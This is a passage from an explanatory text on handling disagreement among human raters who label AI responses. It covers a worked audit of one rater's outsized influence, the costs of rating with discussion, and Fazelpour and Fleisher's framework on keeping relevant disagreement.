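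Suppose Maya, Tom and a third rater, Lena, work in changing pairs. Each pair disagrees on 40 choices between response A and response B, so every rater takes part in 80 disagreements. Because there are only two options, a rater's average influence weight is the share of their disagreements that they win. All three also rate the same 100 cases with known answers.

| Rater | Disagreements won, out of 80 | Average influence weight | First ratings correct, out of 100 |
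|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 58 | 0.73 | 71 |
| Maya | 32 | 0.40 | 84 |
| Lena | 30 | 0.38 | 80 |

Tom has the most influence and the lowest accuracy. If coin tosses had decided the disagreements, his chance of winning 58 or more would have been far below one in a thousand.

The effect on accuracy can be measured on the 100 cases with known answers. Maya and Tom disagree on 29 of them, and Maya's first rating is correct on 21 of those. After discussion, Tom prevails on 20, including 12 where Maya was right, so she keeps only 9 of her 21 correct ratings. The pair's final labels are correct on 80 of the 100 cases, compared with 84 for Maya's first ratings alone. Discussion still does better than settling the 29 disagreements by coin toss, which would produce about 77 or 78 correct labels.

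The developer then sends 60 discussed cases to a second group, and the two groups' labels match on 36. The written reasons show that 20 of the disputes were about a fact, and the groups match on 18 of those. They also match on 18 of the 40 disputes about length or style, which is no better than chance. Discussion seems to work for facts, while the labels on style depend on who was in the group. For the style cases, the developer would do better to keep the first ratings as a soft label.

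This doesn't prove that Tom is a bad rater, because cases with known answers mostly test facts, and he may be a good judge of tone. A sensible first response would be to read the reasons he gave in the 12 cases and let his partners speak first for a while. If the developer tied pay to influence weights, raters would have a reason to argue over every case or to make concessions they don't mean.

The second group is the main expense. For each case, two raters each spend 12 minutes rating and ten minutes in discussion, for a total of 44 paid minutes. Sixty cases therefore need at most 44 hours of work, or $528 at $12 an hour.

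### When to keep a disagreement

The audit can show that a team's agreement is unreliable, but the developer still has to decide which disagreements to resolve. Fazelpour and Fleisher offer a framework for this decision in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025). They call the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement "perspectival homogenization." It can result from a majority vote, a narrow choice of raters, or a dataset that leaves out how the ratings split.

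| Stage | What the developer decides | What Fazelpour and Fleisher advise |
|---|---|---|
| Before rating | Whether disagreement could be informative, and whose views to include | Expect it to matter in complex or uncertain tasks and those that need local knowledge, and recruit people who have that knowledge |
| During rating | How raters communicate | Let them read and answer opposing reasons |
| After rating | What to record and publish | Keep the individual ratings and explain how the project handled disagreement |

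The framework covers disagreements about facts as well as taste. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator notices that an AI response creates a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. The other evaluators miss the risk, so a majority vote would discard the only correct answer.

Recruiting by demographic group is also not enough. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that people gain special insight into an injustice by reflecting on it and resisting it together with others. Members of a marginalised group are more likely to have this insight, but membership doesn't guarantee it. A developer that wants good judgements of hate speech might therefore work with community organisations as well as selecting raters by ethnicity.

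Their advice on communication seems to conflict with the case for independent ratings. They argue that raters who work in isolation cannot learn from each other, and that a better voting rule won't make up for this. The grant panels show the opposite risk, since people who talk may learn only their own group's habits. A developer can account for both risks by first collecting ratings and reasons from each rater separately, then letting raters respond to the reasons and rate again, and keeping both sets of ratings.

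The obvious objections to discussion are cost and delay. Suppose a dataset the size of HelpSteer3 has two raters per comparison, and they disagree on 24% of its 40,476 pairs. Discussing each disagreement for ten minutes would take about 3,200 hours of paid work, adding a fifth to the time spent on rating. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that disagreement brings friction and inefficiency. They suggest having raters exchange written justifications and choosing who sees whose opinions, so that raters meet opposing views where these are most useful. But their argument is philosophical, and they give no threshold for when a discussion is worth paying for. They also accept that some minority opinions don't deserve to be kept, so someone has to judge which ones.

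Cost is a stronger objection to discussing disagreements than to keeping them, since storing both ratings takes raters no extra time.
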